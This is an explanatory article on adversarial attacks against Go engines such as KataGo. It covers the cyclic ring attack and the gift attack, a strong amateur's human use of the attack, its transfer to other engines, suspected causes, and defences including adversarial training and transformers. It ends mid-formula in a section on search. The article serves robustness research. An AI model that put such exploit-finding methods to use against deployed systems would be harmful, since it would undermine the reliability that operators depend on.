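Training a new adversary against the defended version of KataGo produced the cyclic attack. In *Game analysis*, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur (6 dan) on the research team, comments on one game. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move against an earlier version of the final adversary, which used 600.

White plays badly from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%, and a strong human playing Black would also have a large advantage.

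At move 20, White begins to build a small group in one quarter of the board. The group has a "square four" shape, which normally cannot make the two separate empty points a group needs to live, so by ordinary standards it is dead. White plays most of its other stones on the second and third lines from the edge, leaving the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps White later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it leaves many of White's moves there unanswered.

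Black's stones surround the small white group and eventually connect into a ring. From move 74, White starts to build an outer wall around the ring. Closing this wall takes more than 100 moves.

Until White's move 189, Black could still save the ring and win by a huge margin. Pelrine writes that the necessary moves would be trivial for a human at KataGo's normal level, and that someone who had played for only a few months might find them. KataGo plays elsewhere instead, and after move 189 it can no longer save the ring.

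Play continues for 109 more moves, but Black cannot make up for the loss, and White wins by 83.5 points. Margins of this size are typical because a captured ring counts twice under area scoring. If the ring and the points it held were worth 50 points to Black, capturing it moves those 50 points from Black to White, a swing of 100.

The adversary doesn't always complete the plan. Pelrine examined ten games the adversary lost, and in each it had made a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. This was partly because the adversary's search used a low-compute model of KataGo that predicted no defence. In the other six, KataGo broke out by capturing some of the surrounding stones or connecting the ring to another group. Those moves don't prove that KataGo had detected the danger, since they were also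 normal ways to finish a game it was winning.

### How often the attack works

| KataGo version | Visits per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Defended | No search | 1,048 of 1,048 (100%) |
| Normal | No search | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) |
| Defended | 4,096 | 1,007 of 1,052 (95.7%) |
| Normal | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |

The defence had introduced a weakness of its own, but the rows for normal KataGo show that the cyclic attack works just as well without the defence, so it does not depend on that weakness. The attack also settles the argument about scoring, because the adversary wins by capturing a large living group, which would win under human rules too. The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is far stronger than any human, and the adversary still won most of its games when KataGo used ten million visits.

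Training the adversary took about 2,223 V100 days, or 14% of the 15,881 that Wang and colleagues estimate for KataGo. The KataGo estimate is meant as a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. The adversary trained on about a million games, less than 2% of KataGo's number, but those at the end of the curriculum took a lot of computation because KataGo searched so much. A version from partway through training, using 7.6% of KataGo's training computation, won 94% of games against the defended KataGo with 4,096 visits.

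After about 220 million training steps, the adversary was beating KataGo when KataGo played without search. It did this by attacking large groups that had few liberties left, many of which were not rings. Around 270 million steps, it switched mostly to attacking rings. It struggled against KataGo with search until nearly 500 million steps, when it had learned to set traps that take more moves to spring.

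Much simpler strategies do not work nearly as well. A program that played random moves near the edge won almost half its games as White against normal KataGo without search, usually because of the komi bonus. But no simple strategy the researchers tried worked well against KataGo with 4 or more visits, or against the defended version.

### KataGo's confidence before the capture

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often just one move before the adversary captures the ring.

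KataGo's estimate sometimes swings back and forth before it loses the ring. In another game on the same page, KataGo had 4,096 visits and estimated its chance of winning at 91% on move 248. On KataGo's next turn, move 250, the estimate was below 1%. It was back above 99% at move 254, below 1% at 266, 99% at 268 and below 1% again at 272. The adversary captured the ring on move 273. These swings came during a ko fight, in which the players take turns recapturing a single stone and make threats elsewhere in between. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly.

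### An attacker that loses to beginners

Wang, who describes himself as a Go novice, beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. *Human games* shows that he beat the pass adversary by more than 250 points with either colour. The researchers also put the cyclic adversary on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and reached about 17 kyu, a novice rank.

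These results are non-transitive. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs who would have no chance against a professional beat the adversary. No set of Elo ratings can describe this, because a 97.3% score against KataGo would put the adversary about 620 points above it, while the adversary's results against humans put it thousands of points below KataGo.

The link between KataGo and professionals is the least direct because it relies on the chain of engine matches described earlier. The games against humans also have a weakness, because the adversary's search modelled its human opponents as KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary often failed even against other KataGo networks.

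### Why self-play did not prevent it

In theory, the right kind of self-play leaves nothing to exploit. In an idealised version called fictitious play, each player repeatedly finds the best response to the average of everything the opponent has played so far. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, this converges to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy. If a player misjudged rings, an exact best response would attack the rings, and the player would start losing games because of the misjudgement.

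In practice, self-play does not compute exact best responses. Both sides in KataGo's training games misjudge cyclic groups, so the error can survive, as may have happened with Leela Zero's ladder errors. Wang and colleagues expected self-play to have found and removed easy exploits but left hard ones.

Wang and colleagues also note that self-play may not converge in non-transitive games such as rock-paper-scissors, citing Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. A program that always plays rock learns to switch to paper, then to scissors, then back to rock. Each new version beats the last one, but the program never becomes harder to beat.

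Wang and colleagues present their result as evidence against the expectation that comparisons involving a player as strong as KataGo should be mostly transitive. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki et al., 2020) gives a reason for that expectation. It argues that games like Go become more transitive as players get better, so cycles would be a problem early in training.

The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because two of the three links in the cycle involve the adversary, which is weak by any ordinary measure. Results among strong players could still be mostly transitive. KataGo would still be vulnerable, because an opponent does not have to be good at Go to beat it.

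### Exploitability and the attack on AlphaZero

Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, write the loss of a player with strategy π as

δ(π) = v* − v(π, b(π)),

where v* is the player's result if both sides play perfectly, b(π) is the opponent's best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is the player's expected result against it.

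If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and KataGo plays each colour half the time, v* averages 0.5 because one colour always wins with perfect play. KataGo with 4,096 visits scored only 0.027 against the cyclic adversary. If those games were evenly split between the colours, its exploitability is at least 0.5 − 0.027 = 0.473, out of a possible 0.5. This is a lower bound because a better adversary might win more often.

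Timbers and colleagues note that, by this measure, a strong chess engine that loses to one particularly clever line is as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They therefore suggest also measuring how much training it takes to find the exploit. KataGo's weakness to rings was much harder to find than its weakness to passing. It took 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, compared with 0.13% for passing.

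Their own method, approximate best response, resembles that of Wang and colleagues. It holds the opponent fixed, trains a network to beat it, and uses the opponent's policy during search. They first tested it on two small games, Liar's Dice and Leduc poker, where the true exploitability is known. With neural networks, the method found between 86% and 97% of it.

They then attacked a version of AlphaZero they had trained. In Go, their program learned to beat it at every search setting they tried, although training took longer when AlphaZero searched more. The exploit was much like the pass attack, which a different team had found in a different program. AlphaZero passed on a nearly full board, evaluating its position as a certain win, and lost because the computer scoring did not remove dead stones.

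In chess, the method worked against an AlphaZero network trained for 50,000 steps but not against those trained for 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues think their program never beat the later networks and so had no wins to learn from. A curriculum that starts with weaker victims is meant to solve this problem. The failure does not show that AlphaZero's chess was hard to exploit, since the final network without search could not beat Stockfish at its lowest level.

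According to Wang and colleagues, a 2022 version of the work uses a curriculum that increases the victim's search during training, and reports win rates of 90% against a replica of AlphaZero without search and 65% against one with 800 visits. The replica's strength is uncertain because it never played against KataGo or a human. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 800 visits it ranks somewhere between the world's top 300 and slightly above Lee Sedol, depending on which other programs they compare it with.

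## People using the cyclic attack, and its transfer to other Go programs

The cyclic adversary plays at the level of a novice, but a good human player can win by copying its strategy. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, studied the adversary's game records and used the attack himself, without computer help during the games. News outlets reported this in February 2023 as a human victory over a top Go program.

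### How strong Pelrine is

The press called Pelrine an amateur, which in Go only means that he isn't a professional. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for beginners to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan upwards. Barchilon reported for the American Go Association that Pelrine was listed at 6 dan when he won the Colorado All-State tournament 4-0. The Financial Times put him one level below the top amateur ranking. The association named him to the US youth team for the 2012 World Mind Sports Games. Pelrine writes that he has represented the United States twice and teaches Go.

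*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares his level to an international master's in chess. A 6 dan amateur who plays ordinary Go against KataGo has practically no chance of winning.

### Pelrine's games

Pelrine's longest series was against JBXKata005, a bot on the public Go server KGS that ran a custom version of KataGo and had no connection to the researchers. It was the strongest bot available on KGS at the time, ranked 9 dan. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games, or 93%. According to *Human games*, he also captured the ring in the game he lost, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Fifteen games is a small sample, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for his win rate, about 68%, would be an extraordinary result for a human.

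He also won after giving the bot three, five and nine handicap stones, which are placed on the board before the first move. Wang and colleagues write that a human professional with nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent. The handicap did little to help the bot because it later lost a ring of stones worth even more.

The handicap made one part of the attack slightly harder, because the bot's stones surrounded Pelrine's inner group from the start. By move 141 he had closed a wall around this ring of stones, but the wall had many defects. The bot could easily have made its group live or captured some of the stones in the wall. It did neither, and it resigned after losing the ring.

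Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network was a newer one that Wu had trained for a tournament, and it should be at least as strong as the one the adversary had trained against. In the KataGo game, Pelrine had set up the inner group by move 36. At move 95, KataGo's best move was to fill the gap in its own ring. Pelrine had surrounded the ring by move 122, and KataGo resigned at move 210 because it could no longer save the stones.

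Throughout such a game, the human also has to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to be decisive. Pelrine did not do this in his one loss to JBXKata005.

A reader of the LessWrong post asked whether limiting KataGo to 100,000 visits had weakened it, since the adversary had beaten it at ten million. KataGo was weaker at 100,000 visits than at ten million, but another reader pointed out that Wang and colleagues estimate it to be superhuman from about 128 visits.

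### Which program lost 14 games

Early news coverage left some Go players unsure which program Pelrine had beaten. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, RobertJasiek asked a Go forum whether it was KataGo, because the newspaper article was ambiguous. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* states that he defeated "the KataGo system" in 14 of 15 games.

That is roughly right, since JBXKata005 is a version of KataGo. But the 15 games were against a different network from the one Wang and colleagues had attacked, and they were separate from the game at 100,000 visits, so they do not show that Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits in 93% of games.

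The "help from a bot" in the headline refers to Pelrine's preparation. Wang and colleagues found the strategy by training the adversary, and Pelrine then had to recognise when and how to use it in positions that neither he nor the adversary had seen.

### Other people who used the attack

Pelrine said the strategy was "not super-difficult" to learn and that an intermediate player could use it, according to a discussion that quotes the newspaper article *Man beats machine at Go in human victory over AI*. The LessWrong post is more cautious. It says that its readers probably couldn't use the strategy themselves, but that the recipe is reliable for players with good basic skills.

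Some evidence supports Pelrine's view. In RobertJasiek's thread, another player mentions that someone ranked 5 kyu, a middling amateur, had reported a successful attack two months earlier. This is a second-hand report about one player, and it doesn't include the number of attempts. A poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them a nine-stone handicap, according to a comment by Wang under the LessWrong post.

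Wang and colleagues report that others have independently reproduced the human attack against KataGo and made it work against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of the team worked, adds Golaxy to the list on its page *Vision transformer* and reports that an engine with a different type of network is also vulnerable.

The evidence for FineArt and Golaxy, two strong Chinese programs, was weaker at first. When Wang commented in February 2023, his team had seen only a video in which both programs misjudged prepared positions with cyclic groups. He pointed out that this did not prove anyone could reach such a position from an empty board. Reaching one depends partly on the engine's earlier moves.

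Pelrine later learned a different attack, the "gift attack", from another adversary's games and also beat KataGo with it, according to FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go*.

### The adversary against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

The adversary itself did much worse against other engines. Wang and colleagues tested zero-shot transfer by playing it, without further training, against engines it had not trained on. Leela Zero had up to 40,000 visits per move and ELF OpenGo had 80,000. With these settings, both won most of their games against KataGo with 128 visits, so they were probably superhuman.

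| Attacker | Engine | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | KataGo | 4,096 | 973 of 1,000 (97.3%) |
| Adversary | Leela Zero | 40,000 | 8 of 132 (6.1%) |
| Adversary | ELF OpenGo | 80,000 | 5 of 142 (3.5%) |
| Pelrine | JBXKata005 (KataGo) | Custom setup | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Pelrine | Leela Zero | 4,096 | 6 of 9 (67%) |

The adversary won too few games to show whether Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo is more vulnerable. But even a 3.5% win rate is far higher than a novice should achieve. Wang notes that a player with that win rate against the world's top-ranked human would be among the best 250 players in the world, while the adversary loses to Wang. He adds that it won these games by capturing rings, so ordinary good play can't explain the wins.

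### Why the attack transfers better with a human

Against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, the adversary's search still used KataGo's policy network to predict its opponent's replies. The adversary would therefore set a trap that works on KataGo even if Leela Zero would almost always play a different move.

Wang explains that modelling the other engines correctly would have taken a lot of extra programming, and he wasn't sure it would have helped.

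The adversaries' results against older KataGo networks give some reason for this doubt, because they suggest that training also fits an adversary's network to its victim. The final cyclic adversary did well against a network from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, but not against a much earlier one. The pass adversary became more specialised as it trained. Its win rate against the older of its two test networks was above 90% for much of training but eventually fell to about 22%, while its win rate against the latest network stayed near 100%.

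Pelrine knew that he wanted a ring and a wall around it, so he could adapt when the engine played an unexpected move. Against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, for example, he skipped a safer connecting move at move 95 to try to surround the ring. He is also thousands of rating points stronger than the adversary in ordinary play, which helps him keep enough territory and fight when the engine defends.

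The table doesn't show how much of the difference is due to Pelrine's skill, because Leela Zero had about ten times as many visits against the adversary as in the nine games against him. Still, his win at 100,000 visits shows that the larger search is not enough to protect Leela Zero.

The strategy can transfer only if other engines misjudge similar positions, which Wu had tested by hand. In RobertJasiek's thread, Wu recalls giving positions with cyclic groups to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and, he thinks, MiniGo, another reimplementation of DeepMind's method. All of them made the same misjudgements as KataGo. Their styles differ, so some may get into cyclic positions more readily than others, but Wu considered this less important than the adversary having trained only against KataGo. He expected that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would consistently beat the engine it trained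 against.

Wu gives no counts, and he was recalling tests from 2020 or 2021. Although the engines were trained separately, they all use AlphaZero-style training and the same broad type of network, which makes them less independent. But Wu's report fits the results of the games. Pelrine could use the same plan against Leela Zero, which would be hard to explain if only KataGo misjudged rings.

The date of Wu's tests shows that he had known for a year or more before the attack that engines misjudge cyclic groups, so the Financial Times was wrong to call the flaw previously unknown. Wang and colleagues added a way to make KataGo build a ring and then lose it, starting from an empty board. They knew of no earlier case in which anyone had exploited the weakness, although many professionals and amateurs had been using KataGo since 2019.

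### Are there no superhuman Go programs?

The LessWrong post concludes from these games that there are probably no superhuman Go programs, because strong human players can beat the strongest ones. Its original title made the stronger claim that Go had been "unsolved".

Several readers objected that Go had never been solved. A game is solved when the result of perfect play is known, which is a much higher standard than being better than every human. The post's author replied that AI researchers often call a game solved when they only mean that programs are superhuman at it, but agreed to change the title.

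A more substantial objection was that Pelrine didn't beat KataGo on his own, because his strategy came from a long training run against it. The author replied that if you used a computer to prepare for a game against Magnus Carlsen, and it found a refutation of his favourite opening, you would still be the one who beat him. The same would be true if you had learned the refutation from a friend or a book.

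The objector thought this was less clear if the computer had played millions of games against a perfect copy of Carlsen. The author replied that nobody can memorise millions of games, so the computer would have to give you something short enough to remember and general enough to use in new positions, which chess players call a strategy. But even the author would not count a win if the computer had found two strange opening moves that gave Carlsen a stroke.

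The author is right that Pelrine had to apply a general idea in many different positions and that he won fair games with it. The comparison is weaker as an argument about KataGo, because Carlsen would notice after a loss or two that his opening had a problem and play something else, while JBXKata005 kept losing to the same plan game after game. This makes the engine look worse than a human champion in one respect, but it also means the score of a repeated match depends heavily on one weakness.

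The same objector had also argued that the attack was a problem with KataGo rather than with Go programs in general, because the adversary had done poorly against Leela Zero. The objector withdrew this argument after Wang described Pelrine's win against Leela Zero and the positions that other engines misjudged.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about which opponents count when judging whether KataGo is superhuman. Pelrine played on KGS under normal conditions, so the usual definition of "superhuman" does not exclude his games. But that definition was meant for opponents who try to win by playing good Go, and KataGo's strength against them was never in doubt.

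Suppose a share *p* of KataGo's opponents use the cyclic attack as successfully as Pelrine did against JBXKata005, and KataGo beats everyone else. Its average score per game is then

(1 − *p*) + *p*/15 = 1 − 14*p*/15.

If 1% of KataGo's opponents know the attack, KataGo scores 99%. Its score falls below 50% only when more than about 54% of its opponents know the attack. A rating from ordinary games would therefore barely reflect the weakness, even though a player who knows the attack would be a clear favourite in every game.

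The KataGo of early 2023 was superhuman by a wide margin if the word describes results against ordinary opposition. Pelrine's games show that it did not meet a stricter standard, that no human can reliably beat the engine, and the results against Leela Zero and other engines make the post's "probably" reasonable for the Go programs of that time. This standard is much harder to meet, and it is unclear whether a human champion would meet it, since nobody has been able to train an adversary against a frozen copy of one.

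## Why Go networks misjudge cyclic groups, and attempts to repair it

David Wu, KataGo's author, suspects that KataGo's network counts the liberties of a large ring several times. In the discussion under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, he says he is more than 70% confident that this is broadly right. Other researchers have suspected that the cause is the networks' convolutional design or the way they learn from self-play, and Wu's explanation draws on both. Attempts to repair the weakness have provided some evidence about its cause.

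### Counting liberties around a ring

Wu compares a convolutional network, in which information moves only one point per layer, to a game of telephone. To count a group's liberties, each stone could add its own liberties to the count it receives from one side, then pass the sum to the other side. In a row of stones, for example, a stone with one liberty to the north that receives a count of three from the east passes four to the west. A second count runs in the opposite direction. Any stone can then add the two incoming counts to its own liberties to get the correct total. This also works for groups with branches, as long as the branches don't meet again.

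Now suppose 16 stones form a ring with five liberties, each next to a different stone. Let lᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and mᵢ(t) the count that stone i passes on clockwise after t layers. The counts start at zero and grow according to

mᵢ(t + 1) = lᵢ + mᵢ₋₁(t).

In a row of stones, the count stops growing once it reaches the end, but a ring has no end, so the count keeps growing. After 16 layers, every stone passes on the correct number, 5. After 32 layers it passes on 10, and after 48 layers 15, because the count has then gone round the ring three times. A network that relied on these numbers would leave the ring undefended when it was in danger.

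The correct method is to count each empty point next to the group once. Adding up liberties from stone to stone is simpler because it doesn't require keeping track of which points have already been counted. Programmers make the same mistake when they write code that follows connections without marking where it has been, which fails when the connections form a loop.

Small rings around a single empty point cause no trouble, because a few layers can cover the whole shape and such shapes are common. Wu estimates that large rings that are not safe for other reasons occur in fewer than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case appears only every few years. The simpler count is therefore almost always good enough, and training does little to push the network toward the correct one.

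Wu's main evidence is that the misjudgement goes away when he edits a position to put a gap in the ring, even if the inner group still can't get out. Whether the ring's liberties are on the outside or shared with the inner group makes no difference. The post's author had doubted Wu's explanation because KataGo solves simpler problems that involve liberties inside a group. Wu replied that this supports his explanation, since KataGo fails only when there is a large ring.

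However, miscounted liberties do not easily explain why KataGo stays confident almost until the capture. Its input marks stones with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't have to count them when a group is close to capture. Perhaps the network also counts a single eye twice, once from each direction, and judges the group safe because a group with two eyes is safe. This is speculation, and Wu's explanation describes only liberties.

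### What changes inside the network

Wang and colleagues compared the activations in KataGo's network for pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a closed ring and the other with a gap in it. In one pair, taken from a game a team member played against KataGo, changing the colour of a single stone opens the ring but changes the score by at most one point and doesn't affect which groups live or what the best next moves are. Without search, many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

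At layer 26 of about 42, two or three of the network's 256 channels differed across the whole board between the first pair of positions. The same channels also differed noticeably in a second pair, which the researchers constructed by hand, and less so in a third, where the ring was alive. As a control, the researchers made a similar small change to a position whose ring already had a gap, and these channels showed nothing unusual.

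The researchers also gave the same closed ring to nine versions of KataGo, two of which had trained on cyclic positions. Those two differed little from the others in roughly the first 11 layers, but the difference was clear by about layer 21. This fits Wu's explanation, because information takes many layers to travel around a large ring.

The study shows that closing the ring has a large effect inside the network, although it should hardly matter. It does not confirm that the network counts anything twice. Wang and colleagues note that the channels at layer 26 may not be the root cause, since the versions already differ in earlier layers. The study used only four pairs of positions, and the researchers did not alter the channels to see whether the misjudgement would disappear.

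### Training on cyclic positions

In December 2022, Wu began adding cyclic positions to KataGo's training, a method called adversarial training. He picked them from the adversary's games and spent several hours adding contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. At first, about 0.08% of self-play games started from these positions. Go players later contributed more positions, and the share rose to a few tenths of a per cent.

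The original adversary won all 50 test games against the last network from before this change, which used 200 visits. Against a network of the same size from May 2023, it won only 118 of 2,000 games without search and none of 400 with search. Wang and colleagues then retrained the adversary, and it won 47% of games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. It still captured rings, but built them at the middle of one side instead of in a corner.

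Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two further defences. One alternates between training the engine and training the adversary, and the other replaces the convolutional network with a transformer. They wanted an engine that takes a lot of computation to exploit and doesn't lose games through mistakes an ordinary player would avoid. None of the defences met this standard.

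The table shows the main results. The last column compares the computation used to train the adversary, including the earlier versions it started from, with that used to train the engine.

| Engine | Adversary | Adversary's wins | Relative training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained, cyclic | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift attack | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
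| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained, cyclic | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ninth adversary, cyclic | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained, cyclic | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Transformer | Original, cyclic | 2.5% at 512 visits | 393% |
| Transformer | Retrained, cyclic | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

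According to the paper's introduction, retraining raised the adversary's win rate against KataGo's own defence from 0% to 92%, with 8% of the computation used for the defence. The introduction doesn't give the number of visits for the 92% figure, which was presumably measured with a smaller search than those in the table.

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Wu added positions from both of the new attacks to the training. The cyclic adversary's win rate fell from 65% against the December network to 3% against the May network, and the gift attack's fell from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older adversary against the May network. After 293 V100 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the network, the adversary was winning again with a larger, oblong ring.

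Pelrine copied this last attack and beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. He needed more than 20 attempts to win once with the other cyclic attack on that network, at 512 visits, so adversarial training had at least made some versions of the attack difficult for a human.

These results show that the network can learn to handle particular cyclic positions, but they leave open whether it would learn the general rule with more examples, because such games were always a small share of KataGo's training.

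### The gift attack

In the gift attack, which does not involve a ring, KataGo adds a stone next to one of its own, and the adversary captures both by placing a single stone. KataGo could normally capture that stone in return, but that would recreate the position from before the gift, which the rules used in these games forbid. The adversary has arranged the stones so that one of its dead groups then comes back to life.

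A human would avoid this by not offering the two stones. The mistake is odd because KataGo trained with this rule, and its input marks moves that the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that offering the stones would not help KataGo even without the rule.

Wu found that the network's evaluations of these positions did not change when he changed the repetition rule. The rule almost never affects the best move, and similar shapes are often harmless in ordinary games. His best guess is that the network overgeneralises from those games.

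If that is right, double counting around rings is only one example of a wider problem, in which the network learns a rule that works in nearly all of its training games but fails in rare exceptions. Correcting how it counts liberties would not fix the gift attack. But the gift attack is less of a threat in practice because it relies on an oversight only two or three moves deep and quickly stops working with more search. Pelrine reproduced it against KataGo without search, but failed to at 256 and 512 visits.

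### Nine rounds of attack and defence

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues started with the KataGo network and the adversary from the original attack. In each round, they trained KataGo until its results against the current adversary stopped improving, then trained the adversary against the new version of KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

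With 256 visits, each new version of KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it was training on, but rarely 100%, although the adversary's strategy was very weak by ordinary standards. The training also made KataGo slightly worse at normal Go. At 4,096 visits, the final version lost 66% of its games against the original.

Each version of KataGo generally still beat all of the earlier adversaries, probably because the training data still included games from every previous round. A commenter on the LessWrong post had predicted that a convolutional network might instead get stuck in a cycle, learning to guard against rings in one corner and then forgetting that corner as it learned about the next one the adversary used.

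The network failed to generalise. The adversaries varied the size and position of the ring and the shape of the group inside it. Humans can handle all these variations equally easily, because capturing the inner group saves the ring every time, but KataGo seems to have learned each one more or less separately.

The ninth adversary had trained against a long series of KataGo versions, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new one against only the final version. They started from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet learned to attack rings, and the new adversary also learned to attack them. It leaves many of its own stones open to capture and finally threatens to cut the ring in two. When KataGo protects the connection, it fills one of the ring's last liberties, and the adversary captures the whole ring.

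This new adversary hardly ever won at 4,096 visits, and another that the researchers trained did no better. The nine rounds gave KataGo some protection, but the ninth adversary's 42% win rate at 65,536 visits shows that many exploitable positions remained. Many more rounds, or more varied adversaries, might still eventually remove them.

### An engine without convolutions

If the weakness comes from passing information between neighbouring points, a transformer might avoid it, because every part of the board can exchange information with every other part within a single layer. Before anyone had tried this, Wu said he had no idea whether it would help.

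Tseng and colleagues trained a 16-layer transformer through self-play, without any games from KataGo's convolutional networks. They estimate that it matches the best human players at about 32,768 visits. FAR AI reports that it won two of three games against professionals at 65,536 visits. It lost the other after misplaying the Flying Dagger opening.

The original adversary beat the transformer in 2.5% of games at 512 visits, about as often as it beat ELF OpenGo. After retraining, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the transformer at 65,536 visits with a cyclic attack, which was easier to carry out than his attacks on KataGo's defended networks.

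The adversary's compute in the table is high relative to the transformer's partly because the transformer received so little training. Retraining the adversary took 409 V100 days, compared with 563 for training the transformer. So this experiment shows that the transformer has the weakness, but not that exploiting it takes little compute.

The experiment shows that an engine can have the weakness without convolutions, and FAR AI concludes that they are not the root cause. Convolutions could still contribute to it in KataGo, since different networks can make the same error for different reasons. A small convolutional network that the researchers trained for comparison became vulnerable to the original adversary at a lower playing strength than the transformer did, which they take as a sign that transformers may be slightly more robust.

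Tseng and colleagues also acknowledge that 16 layers may be too few to analyse the whole board, and they do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem. They doubt a few more layers would be enough, because the transformer makes the same mistake on smaller boards, where the analysis should be easier. In a position they constructed on an 11-by-11 board, Black is winning, but the transformer gives White a 79.9% chance of winning at 512 visits. When they change one stone to open the ring, its estimate drops to 1.7%.

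A network that alternates between convolutional and transformer blocks may do better. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025) reports that this design improves playing strength and helps with both rings and ladders in Go. According to Tseng and colleagues, an earlier paper on the design found it more robust than a convolutional network of similar size on a fixed set of positions from the original attack, but still vulnerable. That test does not show how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

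Since convolutions are not the sole cause, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely explanation. An engine that only plays a copy of itself may have little reason to explore unusual strategies, so it can settle on a way of judging groups that fails for cyclic ones. All of the vulnerable engines learned through self-play, or probably did. But the researchers did not train an engine another way for comparison, and they note that the problem could also lie in deep learning more generally.

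### Why a fixed attack is cheap to stop

Over the nine rounds, training KataGo to defend took 282 V100 days, while training the adversaries took 5,114, about 18 times as much. Stopping any one attack took relatively little compute because a fixed adversary keeps building similar rings, and KataGo only has to learn to answer those.

An adversary that continues to train needs to find only one kind of ring that KataGo still misjudges, and Wu points out that there are a huge number of kinds. The ring can be large or small and can have a big eye, a small eye or none. The group inside can be alive, dead or unsettled, and each group can have a different number of liberties. Six features with three options each would already give 3⁶ = 729 combinations.

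How many of these variations the engine has to train on depends on how well it generalises. The nine rounds took an average of about 600 V100 days each. At that rate, working through 100 variations would take 60,000 V100 days, more than the 41,511 that Tseng and colleagues estimate for the entire training of the May 2024 network. If learning one variation fixed fifty others, the training would be practical. A human who understands why the ring is in danger may need only one example.

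Most of this computation goes into finding the attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suggest developing faster ways to train adversaries. They also suggest training engines against a varied population of opponents, or updating an engine while someone is trying to exploit it. Such updates would change the conditions of the attack, because adversaries have so far always trained against a frozen engine.

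### KataGo since 2024

The May 2024 network is the newest one that Tseng and colleagues attacked. KataGo had already begun to release larger and stronger convolutional networks that month, but the researchers would have had to change their software to test them.

In 2026, KataGo also released networks based on transformers. According to AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, the strongest of them is much better at analysis with the same number of visits and misreads complicated fights less often. AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, gives no figures for cyclic groups. KataGo's public training run continues, according to its notes for version 1.16.5.

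The 16-layer transformer experiment gives no reason to expect that a transformer design alone removes the weakness. KataGo's transformers may still be more robust than that one, which was trained without added cyclic positions. Good results against the old adversaries would not prove that they are robust, since the May 2024 network also beat those adversaries before losing to a retrained one.

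## Whether more search removes the errors

In theory, a long enough search removes an engine's errors without the expense of retraining. A minimax search that follows every line to the end compares finished games, so its evaluation function no longer matters. Monte Carlo tree search reaches the same result less directly. It keeps revisiting every move, so its estimates keep improving, and a growing share of the visits goes to the best move. The average over all visits therefore approaches the true value.

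Kocsis and Szepesvári proved this in 2006 for UCT, the standard form of the algorithm without a policy network, as Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) recount in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. The proof is little help in practice because the time UCT needs in the worst case grows super-exponentially with the depth of the tree, as Coquelin and Munos showed a year later, and games of Go often last more than 200 moves.

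### How long an unlikely move has to wait

AlphaZero-style engines choose the next move to examine by a rule called PUCT, which picks the highest value of

Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n).

Q is the average value the search has found after the move so far, and P is the policy network's probability for the move. N is the number of visits to the position, n is the number of those that went on to this move, and the constant c controls how much the search explores. The second term grows while the search visits other moves and shrinks each time it visits this one.

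Suppose c is 1.5 and the favoured move's Q is 0.3 higher than the provisional Q of a move with no visits. Ignoring the favoured move's own second term, the search first tries the other move when 1.5·P·√N reaches 0.3, which happens at

N = (0.3 / 1.5P)².

The search first tries a move with P = 0.01 after about 400 visits, and one with P = 0.001 after about 40,000. Ignoring the favoured move's second term makes little difference. If that move's P is 0.9, including the term raises the figures to about 570 and 42,000.

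In the main example from Lan and colleagues, KataGo missed E1 with 50 visits for this reason. With the numbers above, a 50-visit search never tries a move with P below 2.8%.

Trying the move may not be enough. If the network misjudges the positions it leads to, the move's Q stays 0.3 behind, and the search returns only when the second term has made up the difference again. After N visits in total, the move has received about

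n = 1.5·P·√N / 0.3 − 1

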